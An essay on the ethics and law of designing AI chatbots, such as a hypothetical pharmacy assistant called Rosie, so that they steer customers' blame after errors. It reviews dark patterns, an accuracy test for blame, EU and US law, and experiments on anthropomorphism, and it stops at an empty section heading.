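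Whether steering blame counts as manipulation may also depend on intention. Software that tests many replies and keeps those that reduce complaints might settle on a tearful apology, even though nobody at the pharmacy wanted to mislead anyone. Susser and colleagues would not strictly call this manipulation, because they require the influence to be hidden intentionally. On a looser view in the encyclopedia, a design can be manipulative because its designer took too little care to avoid manipulating people. The looser view suits blame better, because a company that tells software to minimise complaints can foresee that deflecting blame is one way to do it.

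Most philosophers think there is a presumption against manipulation, even when it benefits the target, but few think it is always wrong. An interrogator might be justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The usual explanation for the presumption is that manipulation interferes with people's autonomy. Sarah Buss disputes this, because manipulated people still make their own choices and because courtship involves a good deal of harmless manipulation. Opponents of steering can rely on the presumption without settling that dispute, since a pharmacy handling a complaint has no emergency to justify overriding it.

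### Which blame-steering designs are dark patterns?

Interface designers call manipulative designs "dark patterns", a term Brignull proposed in *Dark Patterns* (2010). He observed that people usually attribute bad design to laziness or mistakes, and used the term for designs made with great care and a good understanding of psychology to trick users into doing things they otherwise wouldn't. His examples included airlines that add insurance to customers' baskets unasked, and mailing lists that require a long-forgotten password to unsubscribe. In Part 1 of his later book, *Deceptive Patterns*, he prefers the term "deceptive pattern" and describes a form from *Wired* magazine on which ticking a box meant yes to messages in one row and no in the next.

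Definitions of dark patterns now differ on whether the trick has to be deliberate. Brignull describes the interface as "carefully crafted", but a definition from California's privacy law, included in ACM (2023), applies "regardless of a business's intent".

Brignull's examples all end with the user doing something, such as buying insurance. Blame is a judgment, so a blame-steering design fits his original idea only if the judgment affects what the user does. Rosie's apology fits if the pharmacy chose it to make customers drop their complaints. A pre-ticked box reading "I have checked this answer with a professional" fits even better, because the customer accepts a duty without noticing, as with the insurance in the basket. A complaints page might also make customers read five apologetic messages from Rosie before it shows a telephone number. Brignull criticises a similar design at Gatwick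 Airport, which forces travellers to walk through a shop to get from security to the departure lounge.

If the pharmacy chose Rosie only because shoppers liked the name, Rosie is not a dark pattern in his original sense, though it might be one under a definition based on effects. The same goes for Tesla's use of the name Autopilot alongside warnings that the driver is responsible, since nobody has shown that Tesla combined them to trap drivers.

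### No interface is neutral

Defenders of steering mainly reply that the pharmacy has to put something on the screen. Showing its own logo directs blame towards the pharmacy, and showing only "A system error has occurred" directs it towards nobody. Even a list of the companies involved has to start with one of them. If every design affects blame, they argue, designers can't be wrong to choose the effect they think best.

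Defenders of nudges argue similarly. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define it, is a change in how someone presents a choice that predictably affects what people choose, without forbidding any options or significantly changing economic incentives. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. The surgeon could give both figures but would still have to say one first. Some defenders conclude that choosing the framing deliberately is not manipulative.

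The Stanford Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, so Jones bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for using it to get rid of his rival. Similarly, if a pharmacy chose a design to protect itself, it can't excuse that choice by pointing out that any design would have had some effect on blame.

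The comparison isn't exact, because Jones could have stood still, whereas the pharmacy can't leave the screen blank. But the pharmacy can choose a design for reasons other than its effect on blame, such as how clearly it states the correct dose or how quickly it connects the customer with a pharmacist. The neutrality argument defeats only the demand for a screen with no effect on blame, which nobody could meet.

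It also gives designers who know their screen will affect blame a duty to find out how, just as passengers on a crowded train should hold on to the rail even if they have no wish to push anyone. The pharmacy could ask a sample of customers who runs the chatbot, who tested it and who was supposed to check its answers, and then rewrite whatever had misled them. It would know in advance that the rewrite would probably change customers' judgments about blame.

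A complete ban on influencing blame can't be right. Opponents of steering have to let designers correct mistakes about blame while forbidding them to create any. Susser and colleagues draw a similar line for nudges. They object to nudges that are hidden and exploit a weakness, but not to nutrition labels, which openly help people think about what they eat.

### The accuracy test

One possible rule is that a design may steer blame only towards those who are morally responsible, and only in proportion to their responsibility. In the original wrong-dose case, the design could steer blame mostly towards the pharmacy, less towards the developer, and little or none towards the customer. A contract that makes the developer pay for every error would change who is liable but not these proportions.

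The nearest worked-out proposal concerns emotions about AI systems in general. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, hold that designers should make AI systems that elicit emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' capacities and moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does and a car does not. Designs can go wrong in three ways:

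- Overshooting. Users react as if the system mattered more than it does. A parent might spend money on luxury features for a chatbot companion when the children need emergency dental care.
- Undershooting. Users react as if it mattered less. A system with a human-like inner life might plead to live, but be able to say only "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N."
- Hitting the wrong target. Users have the wrong kind of reaction. A company might make a miserable digital assistant express satisfaction about working 168 hours a week.

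In a brief discussion of blame, Schwitzgebel and Sebo write that it may be appropriate to feel frustrated when a baby spills juice on a rug, but not to resent the baby, who can't yet reason ethically about the consequences of what it does. Likewise, if Rosie can't reason morally, a design that makes customers resent the chatbot overshoots, even if they are right to find it frustrating. The example also shows that a being can have moral status without being morally responsible. A baby matters a great deal but deserves no blame, and the same could be true of a future AI system that could suffer.

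The policy is also useful for thinking about blame because it separates feelings from beliefs. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a system with an expressive face and a label that reads "I am not sentient". Users may believe the label and still feel that the system is sentient. In the same way, a line reading "Our pharmacy is responsible for this error" under Rosie's tearful face might give customers the right belief but leave them angry at Rosie. Since blame often includes resentment, a designer who checks only what customers believe could miss resentment directed at the wrong target.

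But the policy covers only reactions to the AI system. A pharmacy could follow it by giving the program a plain interface that nobody resents, and still hide its own decision to skip the tests. To extend the policy to blame, designers would have to compare reactions to everyone involved.

Freire and colleagues object that the policy assumes someone can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Part of this problem is easier for blame, because the pharmacy's records show whether anyone tested the program on doses, whereas nobody knows how to test a program for consciousness. Working out what share of the blame follows from those records is much harder, and no formula exists for it. The requirement of proportion is therefore best understood as ruling out clear distortions, such as a screen that leaves the customer thinking the fault was mostly hers. Designers can't use it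 to decide whether the developer deserves 20% or 30% of the blame.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

Suppose a designer at the pharmacy expects customers to blame the chatbot whatever it looks like. To prevent this, the designer gives it a false mechanical persona, with grey boxes and the line "Doses on this page come from a table kept by our staff," although no such table exists. Customers who get a wrong dose now blame the pharmacy, as they should.

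This design puts the blame in the right place, but an example from Susser and colleagues suggests that it should still fail the test of accuracy. You love martinis and plan an evening of drinking, though you agree you shouldn't. Friends who know you worry about your weight secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and you decide not to drink. The articles are real and the decision is better by your own standards, yet your friends have manipulated you. The pharmacy's designer has done something worse, because the table is deliberately false.

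The lie also does practical harm. Customers who believe the error came from a table don't know that an outside developer was involved, so they can't give it its share of the blame. They also don't learn that language models can get numbers wrong, and may trust the next one they use. The accuracy test should therefore apply to each cue as well as to the conclusion it produces.

This doesn't rule out every design that aims at a particular effect. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare a designer who corrects for a known bias to a sniper who adjusts for wind. If users tend to overestimate how much of a mind a chatbot has, its designer may play down the human-like features to make their reactions more accurate. Unlike inventing a table, removing Rosie's face for that reason takes away a misleading cue instead of adding one.

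### When people disagree about who is responsible

The test of accuracy is harder to apply when nobody has established who is at fault. The pharmacy might say that the model made an arithmetic error, while the developer says the pharmacy's records contained the wrong tablet strength. Even if they agreed on the facts, they might disagree about how far its warning excuses the developer.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo face the same problem with consciousness, and recommend that designs reflect the disagreement among experts. They add that designs should make users appropriately uncertain, rather than confident in a middle position. The same reasoning counts against telling the customer that the two companies are equally at fault. It would be better to tell her what each company did, which facts they dispute and who is investigating. If the remaining disagreement is moral, the pharmacy can report the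 facts and let her decide who is to blame. Here the accuracy test gives nearly the same result as the original argument that users' judgments are their own.

A company could abuse this by claiming that every embarrassing fact is in dispute. The message "The cause is still under investigation" is accurate on the first day, but repeating it a year later is evasive. Giving a date for the findings and naming an investigator that neither company controls would help, but someone with a stake in the outcome would still decide when to call something uncertain.

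### Protecting someone from self-blame

Steering can also be kind. Suppose a father asks the chatbot how to combine two of his daughter's medicines, whose leaflets do not mention each other. He follows the answer exactly, she becomes ill, and he blames himself. A message saying "You could not have known this was wrong. Checking it was our job" would steer blame away from him, and it would be true. Schwitzgebel and Sebo think designers can be justified in nudging people towards emotions that are both fitting and useful, as this message would.

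The case of the customer with the heart medicine is harder, because the right instruction was in the box. "There was nothing you could have done" might help her recover, but it is false. Schwitzgebel and Sebo leave open whether designers may encourage emotions that are useful but unfitting, though they say this is arguably a kind of deception. If even well-meant manipulation needs a justification, as is commonly held, the pharmacy should look for something true that would comfort her. It could say that the leaflet gave the right dose, but that she had good reason to trust a pharmacy's website and the pharmacy should have tested it. That leaves her with a small share of the blame, which is probably what she deserves, and may help her remember to check next time.

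### Publicity and self-interest

Accuracy has two rivals that are easier to apply. Under a publicity test, a design is acceptable only if it would still work after the company announced its purpose. This fits Susser and colleagues' view that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account and the decision is theirs again. Under a bar on self-serving steering, a company may not use design to reduce its own blame. The tests give different results for several designs:

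| Design | Accuracy | Publicity | Bar on self-serving steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosie's apology, kept to protect the pharmacy | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| False claim that doses come from a table | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Instruction to check every answer, shown to someone who can't | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| True statement that the customer typed the wrong tablet strength | Passes | Passes | Fails |
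| "You could not have known", said truthfully to the father | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Publicity works well for exposing hidden motives. Few customers would be won over by "We gave this program a sad face so that you would be less angry with us." But an openly stated purpose can still be unfair, as with the instruction to check. Some influences also still work after they are disclosed, because people still respond to a face after being told why it is there.

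An outsider can apply the bar on self-serving steering without knowing who was at fault. But the bar would stop an innocent company from saying it was not at fault, and it can also allow steering that benefits a company indirectly. In the experiments on apologies, agents that blamed themselves became more likeable, so a company might gain customers by accepting blame that belongs to someone else.

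The bar therefore works better as a rule about evidence than as a prohibition. A company whose design reduces its own blame should have to show that the design is accurate, using records an outsider can check. Publicity can serve as a quick check before release. Neither test can replace accuracy, because a design can pass both and still leave people believing something false.

### What the law covers

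Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have banned some manipulative design, but they wrote the rules with purchases, personal data and serious harm in mind. Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques are intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or do so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

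Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that all these conditions must hold together, which sets a high threshold. Rosie's apology might meet them if it led a badly injured customer to give up a large claim for compensation. If the customer merely resented the wrong party, the harm would not be significant. The company's intentions matter less, because a harmful effect can be enough. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission counts dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm.

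The exceptions leave plenty of room for steering blame. Under the Act's *Recital 29*, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists examples that the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm, including subliminal techniques that encourage people to stop smoking. By that reasoning, the well-meant lie about the table might escape the ban too. The guidelines also exempt misleading output that results from a model's hallucinations, if the provider has warned users that these can occur. A company's notice that AI makes mistakes can therefore both move blame to the customer and keep the wrong answer outside the ban.

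The developer also has duties. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state that providers of general-purpose chatbots should build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation. They also state that the bans do not affect liability for harm, so the pharmacy can still be sued even if its interface is lawful.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to covering the problem. Its definition of dark patterns, which Deceptive Patterns quotes, includes practices that distort or impair people's ability to make "autonomous and informed choices or decisions", whether "on purpose or in effect". The definition does not require significant harm. But the rule applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it would probably not cover a chatbot on a pharmacy's own website. It could apply to X, where Grok posted its apology,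 although a regulator would have to identify a choice that the apology distorted.

EU consumer law applies to the pharmacy's website, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it protects only consumers, and only their transactional decisions, which include whether to exercise a contractual right. A screen that misled the customer about her right to a refund could therefore break the law, but one that misled her only about who was at fault probably would not.

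American law has similar gaps. When Brignull wrote his book, around 2023, California and Colorado had banned dark patterns only in matters of privacy, such as consent to sharing data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but as Brignull points out in *Chapter 1. A primer on design industry terminology*, "deceptive" has a narrow technical meaning in federal law. Broadly, a practice must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If the pharmacy falsely announced that it had tested the chatbot on doses, the commission would have a straightforward case, since customers would rely on that claim when deciding whether to use the chatbot. Rosie's sad face makes no factual claim, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had bought or given up anything because of it.

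## Does a human-like design take blame away from the company?

People who want to keep blame on companies object to Rosie's sad face even if it is legal, because they expect a customer who blames Rosie to blame the pharmacy less. Freire and colleagues warn that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Brookings expects a similar effect from saying that a system "decided" something. These are predictions about how people think, so experiments can test them.

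Suppose Rosie's face does make the customer blame the chatbot more. The customer may then blame the pharmacy less than she otherwise would, or she may blame it just as much. The face protects the pharmacy only in the first case. The two cases are hard to tell apart, because some ways of asking about blame make it look displaced from the pharmacy when it isn't.

### Sharing out 100 points

Suppose researchers ask the customer to divide 100 points of blame. After seeing a plain screen, she gives the chatbot 10, the pharmacy 54, the developer 27 and herself 9. Now suppose she sees Rosie instead and gives the chatbot 30, which leaves 70 for the other three. She still thinks the pharmacy is twice as much at fault as the developer and six times as much as she is, so she gives the pharmacy 42, the developer 21 and herself 7. The pharmacy gets 12 fewer points, although she thinks no better of it.

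If she had rated each party separately from 0 to 100, she could have given the pharmacy 80 both times, because one party's rating doesn't have to fall when another's rises. But separate ratings have problems too. A customer who already gives the pharmacy 100 can't go any higher, and some people give everyone much the same number.

Shares are the natural measure when people have to divide something, as the mock jurors divided fault. But shares alone can't show whether a persona improves anyone's opinion of the company.

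### Tay, Tony and the company behind them

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, measured blame both ways and got different results. The data come from January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when few participants would have talked to a fluent chatbot.

In the first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as one about a photo app whose AI, Mia, labelled a man's Black friends as gorillas. They rated the AI's mental abilities, such as planning, making intentional decisions and feeling emotions, and then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale, participants assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company. Joo did not vary the AI's design in this study, so the result shows only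 that people who see more of a mind in AI tend to assign less responsibility to the company.

The second study was an experiment with 163 people. One of its stories resembled an incident at Stanford Medical Center in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians received early doses of the COVID-19 vaccine and the hospital's leaders blamed "very complex algorithms". Some participants read about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and *Star Wars* and had a dog. Others read about an AI with no name or biography. This time, participants rated each party's blame separately, from 1 to 7. Tay received about two-thirds of a point more blame than the anonymous AI. Blame on the programmers, the company and the government did not fall and, if anything, rose slightly.

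In Joo's third study, 101 participants read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and they again divided 100% of the responsibility. One version called the AI Tony and described it as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. Participants assigned more responsibility to Tony than to the plain AI, and less to the company in the version with Tony.

The drop in blame on the company was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and that was on a one-tailed test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, which researchers don't usually count as significant. The two-tailed test seems safer because blame on the company had drifted upwards in the second study. Joo also told participants that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions. Those claims about the system's abilities could affect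 blame even without the guitar.

Blame on the company therefore fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total, where assigning more to the AI can reduce the company's share even if nobody thinks better of the company. Joo notes that an earlier study by other researchers had a similar inconsistency, and advises caution. The company also received more blame than the AI even when the AI had a persona. However, the second study's 163 participants were too few to rule out a modest fall in blame on the company, and neither Tay nor Tony was very convincing. Participants rated their minds at about 3 out of 7, compared with just over 2 for the plain versions.

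### Wording that makes the AI the actor

A company can also make its system seem like an agent through grammar alone, by writing that its AI saved lives instead of writing that doctors saved lives with it. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) describe earlier research showing that readers blame a woman more for a fire if "she toppled the candle" than if "the candle toppled". They tested whether making AI the subject of a sentence has a similar effect.

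In the study's story, which is close to the pharmacy case, a language model called "Dr. A.I." gave dangerous health advice that put many patients in hospital. One version presented the model as the actor, and the other presented it as a tool. The 122 participants, all students at the University of South Carolina, rated the AI, the company and the patients separately on a scale from 1 to 100.

On average, the wording made no difference. Across both versions, the average rating was 70 for the company, 49 for the AI and 43 for the patients. But many students chose 0, 50 or 100, and averages describe such data badly, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model of the whole spread of ratings. In that model, the effect of the wording depended on how much experience students had with AI. Only the less experienced students held the AI more responsible when the text presented it as the actor. Both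 groups held the company less responsible in that version, and the drop was larger among the more experienced students.

The students rated each party separately, so the drop in the company's blame can't come from having to divide a fixed total. This makes the experiment the best evidence so far that wording can protect a company. Yet the result doesn't fit displacement very well, at least for the more experienced students, who blamed the company less without blaming the AI or the patients more. Petersen and Almor suggest that these students pictured the AI as the cause but were unwilling to hold a machine responsible. If so, some of the blame disappeared, which would benefit the company as much as shifting it to someone else.

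The result needs repeating with more people, since it comes from one small sample and doesn't show up in the averages. The bar for "experienced" was also low, since the graphs include anyone who rated their own experience with AI above about 20 out of 100. The typical student's rating was 10. Programmers, or people who now use a chatbot every day, might react differently.

A much larger study by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that human-like wording had little or no effect on how people ranked responsibility for harms. Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. One version mentioned how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned the "mechanisms behind them". Of the 815 participants, 718 read one of these versions. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the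 developer or deployer, and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Hou and colleagues used a method that can measure evidence for no effect as well as for an effect, and for the developer's rank the evidence favoured no effect.

A ranking without ties is also a kind of fixed total, because one party can move up only if another moves down. But the fixed-total objection undermines only studies that report a fall, and this one did not. The problem here is that rankings are coarse, since someone could blame the developer far less than before and still rank it first. The remaining 97 participants read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. The warnings made them more pessimistic about AI's effect on society but did not noticeably change how they ranked users and developers, so it may be hard for any text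 to change these rankings. In addition, participants read the human-like wording in general articles, whereas Petersen and Almor's students read it in the account of the harm itself.

Two other studies of wording had similar results. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products and found that human-like wording did not make people trust the products more overall, though they did not ask about blame. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* describes an experiment in which an adviser on a healthcare platform gave wrong medical advice that cost a user money. Describing an AI adviser in human terms had no significant effect on blame, but participants who attributed deeper human traits to the adviser blamed the platform less. Joo's first study also found that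 blame on the company varied with what people already saw in the machine.

### A correlation is not an effect of design

Mello and colleagues (2026) report two studies in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. In the first, 309 people talked to a chatbot that used more or less human-like language, and they trusted the more human-like version more. In the second, 430 people read about good and bad things done by an AI home assistant that was highly, slightly or not at all human-like, then rated how responsible various parties were, including the assistant's creators. A more human-like assistant received more blame. Participants who held the AI more responsible also held the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Mello and colleagues call this strong evidence that responsibility moves from the company to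 the AI.

How surprising the correlation of −0.68 is depends on whether participants divided a fixed total of points among the parties or rated each party separately. With a fixed total, if the parties' shares varied equally from person to person, the correlations between pairs of parties would average −1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of parties. That is −0.5 for three parties and −0.33 for four. If everyone gave the minor parties about the same number of points, the correlation between the remaining two would be close to −1. A correlation of −0.68 would therefore be unremarkable with a fixed total. It would be much more interesting with separate ratings, because raising one party's rating would not force another's down. The abstract mentions ratings of several parties but not whether they had to add up to a fixed total.

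Even with separate ratings, the correlation wouldn't show that the design had moved any blame. Four invented participants are enough to see why:

| Participant | Design they saw | Blame on AI | Blame on company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain | 10 | 90 |
| B | Plain | 50 | 50 |
| C | Human-like | 30 | 90 |
| D | Human-like | 70 | 50 |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.89, stronger than the one Mello and colleagues found. The human-like design also raises average blame on the AI from 30 to 50, but average blame on the company is 70 with either design. The correlation arises because A and C tend to blame companies, while B and D are more inclined to blame machines, regardless of the assistant's design.

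Showing displacement requires a lower average rating for the company among people who saw the human-like version. Mello and colleagues instead base their claim of displacement on the correlation between two ratings. They conclude that companies have a perverse incentive, since a human-like design both increases trust and deflects accountability. The first study supports the claim about trust, but the correlation can't establish the claim about accountability, which may still be true.

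### Voices and baby faces

Designers can also make a system more human-like without changing how anyone describes it. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) asked 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that either spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. The voice made no difference to how responsible participants held the driver or the assistant. Participants only read about the voice, so this is weak evidence about real voices.

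Whether the assistant was active did matter. When the car crashed with the assistant active, participants rated the assistant's responsibility 47 points higher, and the driver's 28 points lower, than when it was switched off. Each was rated on a separate 200-point scale, so responsibility can shift from a person to a machine even when the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total. But Longin and colleagues did not ask about the manufacturer, so their results show only that a driver can benefit.

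Messer, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *From Cute to Incompetent*, showed 262 people a news story about a car that had collided with a cyclist, with a picture of the car. Its front was ordinary, aggressive or baby-faced, with large headlights for eyes and a small grille for a mouth. The car either needed a driver ready to take over or drove entirely by itself. Participants rated separately how much they blamed the car, its occupant and its manufacturer. When a driver had to be ready, people blamed the baby-faced car less than the ordinary one, but this difference disappeared when the car drove itself. The design had no significant effect on blame for the manufacturer in either case.

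Messer and colleagues also conclude that people blame a fully autonomous car more if it has a baby face, because they think it less competent. Their second study, with 146 people, doesn't support this. The baby-faced self-driving car scored 6.0 for responsibility on average, while the average for all the self-driving cars was about 6.4, so the ordinary one must have scored higher. In a third study, with 258 people, a baby face did make a self-driving car seem less able, and people gave more responsibility to cars they thought less able.

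Baby-faced headlights are very different from a chatbot that says "I feel terrible", but the study suggests that human-likeness should not be treated as a single variable. A face can make a machine look innocent or incompetent, and these impressions may have opposite effects on blame.

### Angry customers

A persona can also harm the company's reputation. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2021) combined data from an international telecommunications company with four experiments. Customers who began the conversation angry were less satisfied with a human-like chatbot than with a plain one, and also thought worse of the company. Customers who weren't angry slightly preferred the human-like chatbot.

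Hadi (2019), one of the researchers, adds in the summary *Humanizing Chatbots* that the company's data contained more than 1.5 million customer messages. Hadi also reports that people rated a company 3.52 out of 7 when its chatbot introduced itself as Jamie, and 4.12 when they dealt with an "Automated Customer Service Center". The American Marketing Association, which publishes the journal, explains that angry people are quicker to hold others responsible and to punish them. They also mind more when someone falls short of their expectations.

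This research is older than current chatbots, and an angry customer in 2019 may have been reacting to a bot that couldn't understand a simple request. It also measured satisfaction and opinions of the firm rather than blame. A customer could blame Jamie for a wrong answer and also dislike the company for using Jamie. Still, the findings suggest that Rosie would do little to protect the company. In the apology experiments, agents that took the blame became more likeable, but a woman who has just spent two nights in hospital is probably closer to the angry customers in *Blame the Bot*.

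### Apparent independence

Some recent results suggest that a system's apparent freedom to act matters more than whether it seems human. In the bank-loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, the human took on more responsibility beside an AI teammate, apparently because the AI seemed less free to act. A further study of 601 people did not support another explanation, that people saw less of a mind in the AI. But the slider used to measure responsibility ran from one teammate to the other, so any responsibility the AI lost had to go to the human, and the researchers did not ask about the AI's maker.

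Carro and Lagnado avoided this problem by using a separate scale for each party, so participants could blame one party more without blaming another less. When a careless developer was added to their story about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, participants blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much as before. Another version had no developer, but the AI had two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In that version, blame on a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28.

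Neither change made the AI more human-like, and neither result shows how blame on a company would change. But the results suggest that adding parties to a story can reduce the blame on a person in it, whether or not the added parties seem human. A pharmacy might benefit in this way if its chatbot said it was "checking with the dosing agent". Naming the developer on the screen might also reduce blame on the pharmacy, but in that case the pharmacy would be giving the customer true information.

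### Where the evidence on companies stands

Five of these experiments varied how human-like an AI system seemed and reported what happened to blame or responsibility for its maker:

| Experiment | What varied | How people assigned blame | Result for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo, second study | Name and biography | Separate ratings | No significant change |
| Joo, third study | Name, personality and claims about abilities | Shares of 100% | Slight fall |
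| Petersen and Almor | AI as actor or tool | Separate ratings | Fall in the model, not in the averages |
| Messer and colleagues, first study | Front of a car | Separate ratings | No significant change |
| Hou and colleagues | Wording of general articles | Ranking without ties | Little or no change |

Petersen and Almor found the only drop in blame on the company that doesn't depend on a fixed total of blame, and they changed the wording of a story rather than giving the chatbot a persona. There is better evidence that human-like design increases blame on the AI itself, although not every human-like cue does so. For now, the results fit the idea that people add blame on the AI at least as well as the idea that they shift blame to it from the company.

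These results weaken one argument for keeping blame off systems, but not the argument about agency laundering, since a customer can blame the pharmacy as much as ever and still not know that it skipped the tests. They also give little support to people who want to let systems accept blame, because most of the studies were too small to rule out a modest fall in the company's share of the blame.

### An experiment that could settle it

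In nearly all the studies that measured blame, participants read about someone else's misfortune. Mello and colleagues had people talk to a real chatbot in one study but measured responsibility in another. Crolic and colleagues used records of real conversations but measured satisfaction. In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text and speech. These materials would suit a study of blame, but they measured trust among 1,530 American adults.

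A better experiment could offer participants a bonus for completing a task with the chatbot's help, then include a planted error that loses them part of the money. Researchers would have to repay the money and explain the deception afterwards, which limits how large the loss can be.

The experiment should independently vary whether the chatbot has a persona and whether the screen names the company that runs it. Rosie's original reply has a persona and doesn't mention the pharmacy, while the plain reply "Our pharmacy gave you a wrong dose" drops the persona and adds the pharmacy. If the plain reply attracted more blame to the pharmacy, researchers couldn't tell which change was responsible. They could separate the two effects by testing all four combinations, keeping the error, the apology and any offer of compensation the same in each.

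Participants should first answer an open question about who was at fault, because a list of parties might suggest a company they hadn't thought of. They should then rate each party separately, and finally divide 100 points of blame among the parties. If a human-like design lowered the company's share of the points but not its separate rating, the likely reason would be that the points have to add up to 100.

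Behaviour matters most to the company, so a study could let participants complain, claim their money back through a five-minute form, or give up some of their remaining bonus to reduce the company's payment. Researchers could also record whom the complaints named. Fewer complaints alone wouldn't prove displacement, since people might keep quiet because they liked the chatbot. But if people who saw the persona gave the company lower blame ratings and also made fewer claims against it, that would be hard to explain without displacement.

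The experiment would need far more people than most earlier ones. If 20% of participants complained after seeing the plain version and a persona reduced this to 16%, researchers would need about 1,450 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, so that a null result would count as evidence against displacement.

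Researchers can't ethically reproduce an overdose in a laboratory, but companies already handle serious complaints, and many routinely test versions of their websites against each other. A pharmacy chain could randomly assign customers who report an error to a reply with or without a persona, provided that both replies gave the same safety advice, named the pharmacy and connected the customer to a pharmacist. Outside researchers could then compare complaints, refund requests and legal claims over the following months. Few companies would publish the results voluntarily, so a regulator might have to require it.

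## Do explanations, warnings and disclosures put blame in the right place?

Whatever experiments eventually show about personas, the most popular remedy is transparency. A review of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, which *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* cites, found that explainability and related ideas came up more than any other principle. But "transparency" covers at least four different messages. The pharmacy could tell its customer:

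- that she is dealing with an AI ("This is an automated assistant");
- that it can be wrong ("AI makes mistakes, so check every answer");
- why it gave this answer ("A missed tablet lowers the level of the drug, so take two");
- who answers for it ("Our pharmacy runs this service. Call this number if something goes wrong").

Only the last message names a company she could hold to account. The others can mislead her about who was at fault even if they are true.

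### A refused loan

Many supporters of explainable AI hope that explanations will help people trace a decision back to the humans responsible for it. Gabriel Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations, which a system gives after it has made a decision, could have the opposite effect. Their argument was not about models simple enough for people to follow from the start.

One argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people blame someone for the reasons behind that person's actions. A system that gives reasons appears to have them, which makes it look like a suitable target for blame. It may also seem more capable and more intentional, which tends to increase blame.

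An explanation can also change how people see the person affected by the decision. On one account of human control, people can be responsible only if they understand what a system can do and what its effects will be. An explanation seems to give the affected person that understanding. Some researchers promote counterfactual explanations for roughly this reason. These describe what would have had to be different for the decision to change, such as "You would have received the loan if your income had been higher."

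Suppose a bank's model gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of income, subtracts six for every missed payment on their credit record, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. Ana earns $30,000. Her record shows one missed payment, which belongs to another person with the same name. She scores 24, and the bank refuses her. The explanation on her screen reads "Raise your income to $36,000."

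That is true of the model, since 36 − 6 = 30. It also makes the refusal look like Ana's own doing, because it suggests she could have prevented it. But she learned the rule only after the decision, and few people can raise their income by a fifth to meet a bank's requirement. Lima and colleagues make a similar point about telling applicants that they lack collateral (property to secure the loan), which sounds empowering but gives them nothing they can use.

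The bank could have shown Ana another, equally true explanation: "We would have approved you if your record had no missed payments." She would have known at once that the record was wrong. The advice about income is also true, but it hides the error. Neither explanation mentions that the bank could have set the pass mark at 24, because explanations of this kind vary the facts about the applicant and treat the bank's choices as fixed.

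Lima and colleagues warn that designers, who choose which explanation people receive, could use explanations to scapegoat the system or the affected person. The researchers recommend using models that people can understand from the start where possible, wording explanations so that the algorithm doesn't seem like an agent, and testing explanations on the people who will receive them. Ana's bank could ask a sample of refused applicants what they thought had gone wrong and whose fault it was.

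### Testing the argument

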